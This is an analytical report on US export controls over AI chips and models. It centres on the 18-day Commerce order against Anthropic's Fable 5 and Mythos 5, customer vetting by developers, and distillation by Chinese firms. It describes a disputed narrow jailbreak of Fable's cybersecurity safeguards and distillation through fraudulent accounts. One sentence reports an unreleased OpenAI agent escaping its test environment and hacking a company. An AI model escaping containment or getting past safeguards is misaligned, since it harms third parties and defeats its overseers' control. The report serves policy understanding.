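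Singapore was more careful. In a joint statement quoted in The Business Times' *Singapore to 'carefully' study new US advanced semiconductor export controls*, two ministries said they were exploring with Washington how to arrange "trusted access" for Singapore companies. They also said Singapore does not condone companies that use their association with it to get round other countries' export controls. The ministries seem to be asking for something like the Emirati list of approved buyers, though they did not say so.

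Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, has been the most critical. On 1 December he accepted the rule for American companies but rejected limits on investors from elsewhere, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026). But the rule exempts American companies from the new country licence and restricts everyone else. Anwar can still welcome Chinese data centres to Malaysia, but he can't supply them with Nvidia chips, because the licence requirement binds the seller whatever Malaysian law allows.

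## Foreign users of a hosted model: the American order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Most foreign users of American AI send questions to a finished model on the developer's servers, whereas those who rent chips have to bring a model to run on them. In June 2026 the Commerce Department treated the use of a hosted model as an export. For 18 days Anthropic needed a licence before any foreign person could use Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its two newest and most powerful Claude models. In response, Anthropic switched both off for everybody.

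Fable 5 was the consumer product. Business Standard, which carried Bloomberg's report on the order, describes it as a version of Mythos that Anthropic had blocked from carrying out cybersecurity tasks.

### Eighteen days in June

TechRadar's *'Way out of line'* gives the release date, and Stanciuc's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (2026) reports when access began to come back.

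| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic announces Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 12 June | At 5:21 pm in Washington, Anthropic receives a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick; within hours it disables both models for all customers |
| 15 June | Anthropic's technical staff meet officials at the Commerce Department |
| 16 June | Bloomberg publishes the letter |
| 23 June | Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sues the government |
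| 26 June | A second letter lets listed organisations use Mythos 5 |
| 30 June | A third letter ends the licence requirement for both models |
| 1 July | Access begins to return |

In the second letter, Lutnick wrote that he had found "appropriate safeguards" in place for "certain trusted partners", named in an annex, to use Mythos 5. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), the exemption covered those organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees, but did not change the restrictions on Fable 5. Anthropic described the partners as American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure.

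Mythos came first, even though it lacked the cybersecurity block, because it was going to a short list of known organisations and officials could judge each one. Fable was for the general public, so its safety depended on the safeguards, which officials doubted.

The third letter, quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), told Anthropic that a licence was "no longer required" for either model, including for deemed exports.

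### What Lutnick required

The first letter was an "is informed" letter, so BIS did not have to publish a rule. Anthropic had to apply for a licence before any export, reexport or in-country transfer of the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". Lutnick explained how to apply and threatened civil and criminal penalties if the company did not comply.

He did not order Anthropic to switch anything off. But Anthropic had no licence, and if using the model counted as an export, each answer to a foreign customer could have been a violation.

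Read literally, the order also covered Americans abroad. Anthropic would have needed a licence to answer an American citizen using Fable on holiday in Lisbon because, although she is not a foreign person, Lisbon is a destination.

Lutnick relied on two legal provisions, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out:

- Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act, the 2018 law behind the EAR, lets the department place interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security.
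- Section 744.22(b) of the EAR lets BIS tell a company that it needs a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users, or serve military intelligence purposes, in certain countries, including China and Russia.

The second provision fits the order badly because it concerns the spies of particular states, while the order covered every foreigner in the world, including Canadians and Anthropic's foreign staff. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give some factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence, but says a worldwide requirement on those grounds has no precedent. Lutnick did not explain which intelligence uses he had in mind.

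The first provision also affected investment screening, because technologies controlled as emerging or foundational are critical technologies under CFIUS law. If the order was valid on that ground, Anthropic arguably became a critical technologies business on 12 June and stopped being one on 30 June. A foreign investor who agreed between those dates to buy Anthropic shares that came with a board observer's seat might have had to file with CFIUS.

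### Two accounts of the danger

By 16 June the Trump administration had not publicly explained the order. The fullest account on the government's side came from David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, as reported in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026). Sacks said that a "highly credible trusted partner" of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated a jailbreak, a way round Fable's safeguards, and that the flaw allowed the "operability of a cyber weapon". By his account, the administration asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and issued the order reluctantly, as a last resort, after Anthropic refused. He said Anthropic had put its consumer product ahead of safety.

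The partner was reportedly Amazon. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, writes that the information came from a researcher there and that chief executive Andy Jassy passed it to officials. Amazon has invested heavily in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, so it had little obvious reason to exaggerate. According to press reports that Mayer Brown summarises, the concern was that the method unlocked abilities Anthropic had meant to block, such as finding unknown software weaknesses and writing working code to exploit them.

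Anthropic responded the same evening in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company said officials had given it only verbal evidence. It also said it had reviewed a demonstration in which the technique identified a small number of minor, already known vulnerabilities, and had found that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify them without a bypass.

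Anthropic distinguishes a narrow flaw of this kind from a "universal" jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of forbidden abilities. It said that its own staff, the American government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private organisations had tested the safeguards for thousands of hours in total without finding a universal jailbreak. It expected people to find one eventually, and it aimed to make bypasses narrow or expensive and to catch them by monitoring, for which it kept customers' data for 30 days. It argued that no developer could release a new model if a narrow flaw were enough to recall one.

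The two accounts differ more about how serious the flaw was than about what happened. Anthropic's statement does not mention a request to fix or withdraw Fable, but a company that thought the flaw trivial might well have refused one. The outside evidence on how serious it was leans towards Anthropic's view. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, reports that at least one security researcher who saw the underlying work called it defensive research and not a jailbreak, and that a group of cybersecurity experts wrote to the government asking it to reverse the order. But Anthropic made the comparison with other models itself, and the government did not publish an assessment that outsiders could compare with Anthropic's. The government lifted the order after 18 days, but this doesn't show how serious the flaw was, because officials might have been satisfied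 with new safeguards or concluded that they had overreacted.

Another possible explanation for the order is a reported worry among officials that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos and might copy its abilities. Hoefer mentions the report, but it has a single source, and Anthropic says that officials never raised the issue. This worry would explain an order about foreigners better than the jailbreak does, because a jailbreak works just as well for criminals in the United States as for those abroad. The order would still make sense as a response to the jailbreak if export law was simply the quickest tool available.

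Some observers suspected that the order reflected a government grudge against Anthropic. The Pentagon had tried to label the company a "supply chain risk" earlier in the year, and Anthropic was still fighting its exclusion in court. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, publicly celebrated the order. Rozenshtein adds that the government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable abilities. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the release of its own new model at the government's request. This makes a campaign against one company less likely but doesn't rule it out, since only Anthropic received an order.

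The dispute raises the question of when a government should restrict a model, and Hoefer separates two approaches. Officials can ask whether a model adds to what an adversary could already do with other tools, which is in effect Anthropic's defence. Or they can act whenever a model has a dangerous ability, even if other tools offer the same ability. The first approach keeps restrictions rare and avoids punishing American companies for abilities that anybody can get elsewhere. There is also a serious argument for the second, since a government cannot take back an ability once it has spread, and proof that a model adds something new may come too late. The second approach is also much easier to apply, because officials need to test only the model itself. Hoefer expects governments to move towards it for that reason, which seems right. But nearly every leading model has some ability that an official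 could call sensitive, so the second approach would need some further limit to work.

### Why Anthropic could not sort its users

Anthropic said it had to disable the models for all customers to be sure of complying. According to The Next Web (2026), this was because the company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time.

The law requires Anthropic to know a user's citizenship, which neither an internet address nor a payment card establishes. An internet address usually shows roughly where a request comes from, but it would not distinguish a French student in Boston from her American flatmate, and a foreign user can make a connection appear to come from the United States. A payment card shows which bank issued it.

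A passport alone would not show whether a user was foreign under the EAR, which do not count a Canadian with a green card as foreign. To apply the test, Anthropic would have had to collect both passports and immigration papers from Fable's users, whose number it put at hundreds of millions.

Many companies build products on a model and pass their own customers' questions to it through an API, a connection that lets one program use another. The developer sees a request from an American software company and may know nothing about the person who typed it. Anthropic therefore could not have complied alone, because each of these companies would have had to check its own users first. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised developers and their customers to consider whether they needed internal controls for checking users' nationality.

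A narrower shutdown might have been possible for a few customers, such as American agencies that already know their staff's citizenship. Reddie suggests that turning off access may also have served a political purpose for Anthropic. That is possible, since a worldwide shutdown drew far more attention than a partial one would have. But the letter took effect as soon as it arrived on a Friday evening, and no company could have checked the citizenship of millions of users that night.

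The second letter avoided the problem by exempting the listed organisations together with their foreign employees. Access then depended only on which organisation a person worked for, which is a much easier test to apply. BIS took a similar approach in July when it approved chip buyers in the Emirates by name.

### Is the model a controlled item?

The legal argument for the order holds only if export law controls the model and letting somebody use the model counts as "releasing" it. In that case, use by a foreign person in the United States is a deemed export, and the government can require a licence for it.

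The first claim is the strongest, provided that "the model" means the file of weights. The file is in the United States and is American, so it is subject to the EAR unless an exemption applies. Section 744.22 applies to any item subject to the EAR, whether or not it is on the Commerce Control List. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, calls the weights "the actual technology item itself".

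Lutnick, however, applied the requirement to the models and did not mention weights. According to Mayer Brown, this would be the first time Commerce had treated an AI model itself as controlled technology. The EAR define technology as information required for the development, production or use of another item, and Lutnick did not name one. The definition includes the word "models", but that wording goes back to at least 1996, long before companies sold access to chatbots.

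Anthropic also had a possible defense, because the EAR do not cover published software and technology. The Harvard Law Review essay considers this plausible for a product that so many people use. But this defense is harder to make because Anthropic lets the public use Fable while keeping its weights secret.

The exemption for published technology does cause trouble for the government in another way. The order controls an export only if using Fable amounts to receiving it. But in that case Anthropic had already released Fable to anyone who opened an account, and it begins to look published. The government could reasonably reply that material counts as published only if recipients are also free to pass it on, and that users accept terms limiting what they do with Fable. But hundreds of millions of people would then have received a secret technology, which is an odd result. Mythos 5 doesn't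 raise this problem, because only selected organisations may use it and so it is plainly not published.

### Does an answer release the model?

The second claim is much weaker. The Canadian engineer from the first section works in California on a visa, so showing controlled source code to her is an export to Canada. But if she asks Fable to draft an email, she learns nothing about how the model is built.

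In a 2016 rule, BIS explained that "merely seeing an item briefly" is not necessarily a "release" of technology, and that theoretical or potential access is not one either, because it does not reveal the technology. A release requires the foreigner to actually learn something controlled. Fable's users can learn what the model does without learning how it works.

The deemed-export rule excludes object code, the compiled form of a program, which supports the same conclusion. The exclusion lets a foreign employee run a controlled program, and a Fable user gets less than that because she has no copy of the model.

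For users abroad, the government doesn't need to rely on a deemed export if something actually leaves the country. But the weights stayed on Anthropic's servers, and only the models' answers went abroad. In its old advisory opinions on cloud computing, BIS treated that kind of use as outside the EAR, and it was lobbying for the Remote Access Security Act, whose sponsors evidently thought the law needed changing.

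The government's best reply is that access may give away something of the model if a rival can distill it, meaning train its own model on enough of Fable's answers to reproduce much of what Fable can do. The Harvard essay compares this to object code. A skilled engineer can work backwards from object code to source code, though slowly and imperfectly, yet the EAR do not treat handing over object code as a release of the source code. It is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should be a stronger reason to find a release.

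The comparison with object code has a limit. Nobody has to assume that object code will be reverse engineered, but a developer can sometimes see an account sending an enormous number of systematic questions to a model. A court might then accept that a release had taken place, because the transfer would no longer be just a possibility. That would support a control on the people sending the questions, but not a licence requirement for ordinary foreign users, such as a Canadian who wants help with an email.

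Even if every use were a release, the deemed-export rule would treat the engineer's use as an export to Canada, and section 744.22 concerns military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia. The order's worldwide reach therefore has to rest on the power to place interim controls on emerging technology. That power fits better because it applies to a technology and not to a particular group of users, but it allows controls only on exports, reexports and transfers, and it does not make the use of a service one of these.

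### Could the answers be the controlled technology?

Rozenshtein suggests a way to avoid the problem of release. Technology under the EAR is information, so an answer from Fable may itself be controlled technology if it is necessary to develop or use an item that the EAR control, such as software for cyberattacks. The user receives the answer, so there is no need to argue about whether she received the model.

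This argument is probably right for some of a model's answers. If a developer's employee emailed a foreign hacker the missing step in a controlled attack tool, that could be an export, and it's not obvious that the result should change if a model wrote the step instead.

But it doesn't describe what Lutnick did. He imposed a licence requirement on two named models without mentioning their outputs or saying which controlled items those outputs might help someone make. The Harvard essay adds that the outputs did not yet exist when he wrote, so controlling them in advance looks like controlling potential access, which BIS has said is not a release.

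The theory would also justify a much smaller restriction, covering only dangerous answers, since almost all answers have nothing to do with weapons. To justify a ban on all foreign use, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not block the dangerous answers. The legal question therefore depends on how serious the jailbreak was, which the two sides disputed from the start. Rozenshtein, who wrote three days after the order and before Bloomberg had published the letter, thought the legal framework at least plausible on its face. The Harvard essay, written with access to the letter's text, calls treating a prompt and its answer as a release "a considerable stretch". On the question of access, the essay is more convincing.

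The essay also finds problems with other laws that might have served the government better. The Treasury has set a precedent for controlling a service directly by using its sanctions powers to restrict some cloud-based services for Russia. But those powers come from the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which bars the government from restricting "informational materials", and these arguably include a chatbot's answers. The Treasury also has no equivalent of the "is informed" letter. A separate emergency order on information technology covers risky imports from foreign adversaries, not exports to everyone.

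### The lawsuit

Legion LegalTech is an American company that makes software for trial lawyers, but some of its developers are Canadians who work from Canada. It had built its development around Fable 5. The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026) quotes the company's claim that it "lost the latest tool at the centre of its development instantaneously". The company called the harm existential because its competitors would not wait for it to catch up.

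Legion LegalTech sued the government but not Anthropic, which it said had only obeyed a command under threat of penalties. It asked the federal court in Washington, DC, to cancel the order and signalled that it would seek an injunction to block enforcement. Legion mainly argued that the order went beyond what the Export Control Reform Act allows, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). It also argued that no export classification covers access to a model hosted in the cloud, and that Fable and its answers are informational materials.

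Legion was a good plaintiff because it was an American company with Canadian staff and no visible connection to Chinese or Russian military intelligence. Its case showed how far the order went beyond the regulation Lutnick cited. Its claim of existential harm is less convincing, because Anthropic's other models stayed available throughout, Fable had been on sale for only three days, and Legion must have managed without it before 9 June.

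The court never decided the case. Legion dropped it after Anthropic restored access, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a notice from Spencer Fane, the firm that represented Legion. Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, said the case was about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process".

So the government's argument that using a model is an export remains unresolved. An order that lasts 18 days is very hard to challenge, because the customers it harms lose their reason to sue when it ends. Anthropic had more at stake than Legion and could have sued too, but it said it believed the order was a misunderstanding and worked with officials to end it. A company that needs the government's goodwill for its next model has good reason to cooperate rather than sue.

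### Classification 4E091

When Lutnick wrote to Anthropic, the Commerce Control List still had one entry for AI models, 4E091, but he did not use it. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 had created the entry. According to JD Supra, it required a licence to send the weights of certain closed models to any country if they were trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. Performing that many operations would take 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips almost four months, assuming they ran perfectly at very roughly 1,000 trillion operations a second each.

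King & Spalding, a law firm, notes that the entry did not cover models trained with less computation or open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights. The government therefore controlled the files that companies were already guarding and left alone the ones that anybody could download, for which a licence requirement is of little use.

Even 4E091, the rule that went furthest in controlling AI models, would not have covered Fable's ordinary users. It applied to model weights, not to hosted access, so a developer would have needed a licence to install a copy of its model in a foreign data centre, for example, but not to let foreigners use a hosted model.

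BIS never enforced the entry. In May 2025 the Commerce Department said in a press release that it planned to rescind the Diffusion Rule. According to the law firm Pillsbury, Senator Warren asked the head of Congress's audit office in November 2025 to decide whether that press release was a rule. An agency normally has to send its rules to Congress, which can overturn them. If a press release can suspend a published regulation, an agency can avoid that step.

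4E091, the Diffusion Rule's control on model weights, stayed in the regulations until 19 November 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security formally withdrew the rule, adding that it "has never been enforced". Several commentators describe the rule as already rescinded by June 2026, which was true in practice but not in law. According to Holland & Knight, the withdrawal also removed the provision that had extended the control to weights produced abroad.

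The November rule put new controls on chips and servers. It did not replace 4E091 with anything for models, so a developer can no longer look up its model on the control list and can learn of a restriction only from a letter addressed to it, as Anthropic did. Mayer Brown points to a middle course, in which BIS would identify the technical features that worry it and publish them under 0Y521, a holding category in the export classifications, so that every developer could see the limit.

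### GPT-5.6 Sol and the next models

On 26 June, the day of the second letter to Anthropic, OpenAI announced a new generation of models, including GPT-5.6 Sol. It had shown the government what the models could do. At the government's request, it released them first to a few "trusted partners" and told officials who was taking part. OpenAI called this a "short-term step" towards wider availability within weeks, while it worked with the administration on "a repeatable process for future model releases". According to Axios, it also said that the government's reviews of its model were not sustainable.

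OpenAI's customers ended up in much the same position as Anthropic's, because selected organisations could use the model and the public could not. But OpenAI limited the release itself, at the government's request, and the limit applied to Americans as much as to foreigners. OpenAI's wording leaves unclear whether officials approved the partners or only received their names. The difference between a request and an order may not have meant much at the time, since two weeks earlier the government had shown what it could do to a developer that did not cooperate.

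The process that OpenAI referred to comes from an executive order of 2 June, which set up voluntary cooperation between developers and the government on releasing the most advanced models. The government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests models before release under agreements with the main developers, and has examined what the models can do with their safeguards removed. According to Hoefer, the government still lacks a published standard for which test results lead to which restrictions. Without one, a developer can cooperate fully, as Anthropic says it did in the weeks before Fable's launch, and still receive a letter three days after the release.

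Neither side objects to the government having the power to stop a release. In an essay published days before the letter, Amodei argued that the government should be able to block a model if outside assessment shows that it poses unacceptable risks, with protection against favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Anthropic repeated this on 12 June and asked for a statutory process "grounded in technical facts". Rozenshtein also wants Congress to write the standards and the procedure.

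In July 2026, Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the House after an OpenAI agent broke out of a test environment and hacked a technology company, according to DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026). DW identifies the model as a version of GPT-5.6 Sol that OpenAI had not yet released. Because the incident happened during an American developer's own tests, a licence requirement for foreign users would not have prevented it.

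## How AI developers vet foreign customers themselves

When the Commerce Department lifted its order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic went back to deciding for itself which foreigners could use them. Developers vet most foreign users of American models under their own rules, which they write into their terms of service. They check customers as far as they can and close the accounts of those who break the terms.

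### Country lists and the ownership rule

OpenAI and Anthropic each list the countries where they offer their products, and China is on neither list. RTÉ reports that Anthropic also excludes Russia, North Korea and Iran. A country list screens customers by location, so it should stop a user in Shenzhen, but a Shenzhen company's subsidiary in Singapore could open an account like any other Singaporean business.

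Anthropic changed its terms on 4 September 2025 to go beyond its existing country restrictions, according to Free Malaysia Today's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025). The new terms, announced in Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025), bar organisations that are subject, through their ownership, to control from places where Anthropic does not offer its products, wherever those organisations operate. This includes any entity "more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in unsupported regions".

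Anthropic's main reason for restricting companies under Chinese control was that Chinese law can compel them to share data or help the intelligence services, even if their staff abroad would rather not. Such a company could use Claude to build products that end up serving the military. It could also train its own models on Claude's outputs, or use Claude "to compete globally with trusted technology companies" from the United States and allied countries. The concern about competition is at least partly commercial.

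The Shenzhen company from the first section owns all of its Singapore subsidiary, so the rule bars the subsidiary, and would bar its Delaware company too. The Canadian engineer in California could still pay for Claude herself, because the rule covers only organisations.

Suppose the Shenzhen company holds only 40 per cent of a Malaysian software firm, which is below the threshold. If a Malaysian family owns the other 60 per cent, it can outvote the Chinese shareholder, so Anthropic should accept the firm. If hundreds of small investors own the 60 per cent, the Chinese shareholder will win most votes, and Anthropic could reasonably conclude that this shareholder controls the firm. The announcement does not define control or explain how to count a stake held through several companies. If a Chinese company owns 60 per cent of a holding company that owns 60 per cent of the customer, its stake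 is 36 per cent by multiplication, but it can decide every vote.

A listed company with dispersed shareholders may have no majority owner. If its headquarters are in China, the country list still excludes it, and the ownership rule excludes its subsidiaries. The Decoder, citing the Financial Times, names Tencent and Alibaba among the companies the rule could affect. A company with headquarters in Singapore whose shares are owned by thousands of Chinese individuals is probably allowed, because the threshold counts only stakes held by companies and scattered individuals rarely act together.

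The BIS ownership rule of the same month, since suspended, applied to ownership of 50 per cent or more, so it would have covered an equal joint venture with a company on the Entity List, unlike Anthropic's threshold.

### What each check establishes

Anthropic did not explain in its announcement how it finds out who owns a customer. Developers combine several kinds of evidence, all of them incomplete.

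| Check | What it establishes | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Location | Roughly where a connection comes from | Who the user works for, and where she really is if she connects through another country |
| Payment details | Which bank or card paid | Whether the card is stolen, and who uses the account |
| Identity documents | That the applicant is a particular person | Her employer, and whether she shares her access |
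| Corporate ownership | Who holds the shares on paper | Control through contracts or a shareholder acting for someone else |
| Stated purpose | What the customer has promised | Whether the promise is true |
| Monitoring of use | What the account does, and whether other accounts behave the same way | The person behind it, and often the intention |

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a large-scale failure of location checks. The Chinese developer Moonshot reached Claude through 5,380 fraudulent accounts, most of which appeared to be in Singapore and Japan.

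Identity checks are stronger, but developers do not require them of every user. In 2025 OpenAI introduced an identity check for organisations that use its models through an API, though an analyst told IT Brew (2025) that it verified the organisation and not its individual users. Anthropic can require proof of identity when its systems detect signs of resale or of use from an unsupported country, and it bans accounts that fail to provide it. It has also tightened checks on educational, security research and start-up accounts, which fraudsters had exploited most.

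A customer's stated purpose can be true and still not show whether it is safe to give them access. Anthropic found biologists in unsupported countries whose work could lead to medicines or to weapons. It concluded that it cannot reliably determine such users' intentions with its filters, and that it could safely offer the strongest biology abilities only through a programme for trusted users.

Monitoring catches much of what the other checks miss, but a ban may not keep users out for long. In May 2026 Anthropic banned the accounts behind a platform that gave researchers hidden access to Claude, and the operator returned within days.

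### Programmes for trusted users

Both developers already run such programmes for cyber security. A model that finds weaknesses in software helps people who exploit them as well as people who repair them, so each developer gives the fullest version only to organisations it has vetted.

Anthropic began Project Glasswing in April 2026 by giving about 50 partners access to Claude Mythos Preview. Information Age's *Anthropic gives Mythos AI to Australia's cyber defenders* lists Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia among the early users. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the partners had found more than 10,000 serious security flaws by June, and that about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries would join.

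Anthropic selects partners mainly by how much damage an attack on their software could do. It estimates that for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Many run power, water or health services, or maintain software that such services depend on. New partners must also meet security requirements, which Anthropic did not list. It plans to expand a separate Cyber Verification Program to give many more organisations similar abilities for particular defensive tasks.

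OpenAI takes applications through Trusted Access for Cyber, which it launched in February 2026 with automated identity checks and later expanded with higher tiers, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. Individuals must show government identification. Since 1 September, they have also had to log in with a passkey stored on a physical device or return to ordinary access, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*.

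Organisations that apply to OpenAI for access describe their security work and certify that their answers are correct. OpenAI decides whether to approve them by weighing their identity, the risk, the intended use and how much they could help other defenders. Its published terms allow only defensive and authorised security work by the customer's own staff, and forbid the customer to share or sell its access. They ban assistance to sanctioned entities but do not mention nationality. Government users have a separate tier that excludes offensive operations.

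OpenAI's approach is more open to small foreign security firms, which can apply without having software that 100 million people depend on. But it relies heavily on what applicants say about themselves. Anthropic can investigate 200 organisations much more thoroughly than OpenAI can investigate everyone who fills in a form.

### How allied governments fared

Before June 2026 the American and British governments had access to Mythos Preview, but most other allies did not. Anthropic reportedly briefed Australian agencies without letting them use the model. In June it gave Australian organisations access, and Canada's minister for AI confirmed that the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security had access, according to BetaKit's *Canadian government gains access to Anthropic’s powerful Mythos model*. The Financial Times listed eleven other countries, including France, Germany, India and Japan, but Anthropic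 did not publish a list.

The White House was partly responsible for the delay. In April it rejected Anthropic's plan to admit about 70 more companies, as reported in The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access*. Officials feared that Anthropic had too little computing power and that new users would limit the government's own access. The American government could therefore influence who used the model months before it issued any order.

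The European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had the most difficulty getting access. The European Commission held four or five meetings with Anthropic after the April announcement and then sent officials to San Francisco, according to The Next Web. Anthropic also declined to meet members of the European Parliament, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. According to IAPP, a Commission spokesman responded that the EU's AI Office would gain enforcement powers in August and would use them to get access if necessary.

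By 1 June Anthropic had agreed to give ENISA access to Mythos, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026). After the American order of 12 June, Anthropic told the agency that access was no longer possible. Techzine's *Small group of users retains access to Mythos* reported that some other partners, including the security company Dragos, could still use Mythos Preview, which the order had not explicitly mentioned. Nobody outside Anthropic knew how it had decided which partners would keep access.

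The Commission confirmed on 10 September that ENISA had Mythos 5, according to Newman (2026), *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model*. Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* reports that ENISA did not get the newer version 5.1. The American order covers only 18 of the roughly 100 days between Anthropic's agreement and the Commission's confirmation, so it doesn't explain most of the wait. OpenAI gave ENISA its GPT-6 Astra model within about a week of release, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*.

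Canada had an easier time, but Jon Ferguson of the Canadian Internet Registration Authority told BetaKit that Mythos showed how vulnerable the country is without its own AI.

### Counting distillation

Developers routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper ones, but they object when a rival does it in secret. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of these, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000.

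On 10 June Anthropic told two senators that operators linked to Alibaba had used almost 25,000 accounts for 28.8 million exchanges with Claude between 22 April and 5 June, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*. Anthropic's September report gave much larger figures.

| Developer | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Approximate daily average |
|---|---|---|---|
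| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | 20,000 |

These add up to about 190 million, but they cover different periods, and DeepSeek ranks second instead of third by daily average. The Alibaba figure also overlaps with the one in the June letter, so those two can't be added together.

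The number of exchanges is a poor measure of how much a rival learned. Anthropic says that Moonshot passed some of its own customers' questions to Claude, presented the answers as coming from its Kimi model, and kept at least some of them for training. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up material it had already collected. A small number of good answers can still be very useful. *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a Reuters investigation carried by The Straits Times, describes a 2024 paper from Shanghai Jiao Tong University in which researchers turned about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 into 10,750 training examples for an Alibaba model.

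Anthropic attributes the campaigns by comparing internet addresses, payment methods, the timing of requests and the technical data attached to them. In February it said this data matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and the timing of MiniMax's campaign fitted the company's published product plans. Other companies had seen some of the same actors on their own systems. This is good evidence if Anthropic describes its records accurately, but it has not published them, so outsiders can't check.

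A Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job advertisements and other documents provides some independent support. It found that distilling American models had spread from universities into industry. In an April 2025 paper, Alibaba researchers described using OpenAI's models to produce training material for smaller Qwen models. The documents confirm the practice but not the use of fraudulent accounts.

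OpenAI says it stopped an attempt to extract its models' protected reasoning and linked part of that attempt to people associated with Moonshot, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). Moonshot denies that distillation explains the gains in its Kimi K3 model and credits changes to the model's architecture. Other objections concern the line between copying and normal industry practice, which Fortune (2026) questioned in the case of the February accusation.

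An American official told Reuters that industrial-scale distillation was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several, alongside better engineering, data and model design. Z.ai missed its November release date for GLM-5.5, and a person familiar with the matter blamed this partly on better safeguards against distillation, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). If that person is right, distillation mattered a good deal to that model, but the evidence is one anonymous account of one delay.

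Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted by VOA, expects safeguards against distillation to slow developers' updates between major releases, while limits on computing power affect the large training runs behind those releases. In his view, distillation helps Chinese developers improve a model but does not replace the chips they need to build it.

### The official response

Distillation isn't illegal, and American export controls don't cover it when it happens through accounts like these (Osmonbekov, 2026). But the rivals did break a contract, because OpenAI and Anthropic both restrict the use of their models' output to train competing systems. That restriction also applies to American customers.

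Commerce Department officials raised distillation with Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July 2026 and warned that some of it could amount to theft of intellectual property. The Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against actual theft, but promised nothing specific. On 23 July the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, wrote that "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table" for covert distillation on an industrial scale.

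According to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026), American authorities publicly accused Chinese companies of distillation in September but had not put any on the Entity List over it by mid-October. Meanwhile, Chinese developers have asked their own industry regulator how to distinguish ordinary use of a foreign model from organised collection of its answers.

### Do developers know their users best?

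Anthropic argues that AI companies can see threats in how people use their models that governments cannot. Among the questions that Moonshot relayed, Anthropic found one user, probably connected with the Chinese military, who was analysing surveillance footage of a particular person. This supports Anthropic's argument, because an export licence application would not have revealed what the user was doing.

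The user thought he was talking to Kimi, and Anthropic did not know it was serving him until it investigated. Developers know much more about what their users do than about who they are. That is enough to find suspicious patterns and close accounts without cutting off everybody else, but it is a weaker basis for deciding who should have access in the first place.

The developers' claims may also serve their commercial interests. Anthropic sent its letter about Alibaba nine days after filing confidentially to sell shares to the public. If Chinese rivals depend on copying Claude, that strengthens the case for the chip controls Anthropic supports and may reassure investors worried that those rivals are catching up. Some critics see the limits on Mythos as marketing, because a model too dangerous to sell sounds impressive. These interests are a reason to ask for the records, but they don't show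 that the accusations are false. Anthropic also loses sales by refusing Chinese-owned customers.

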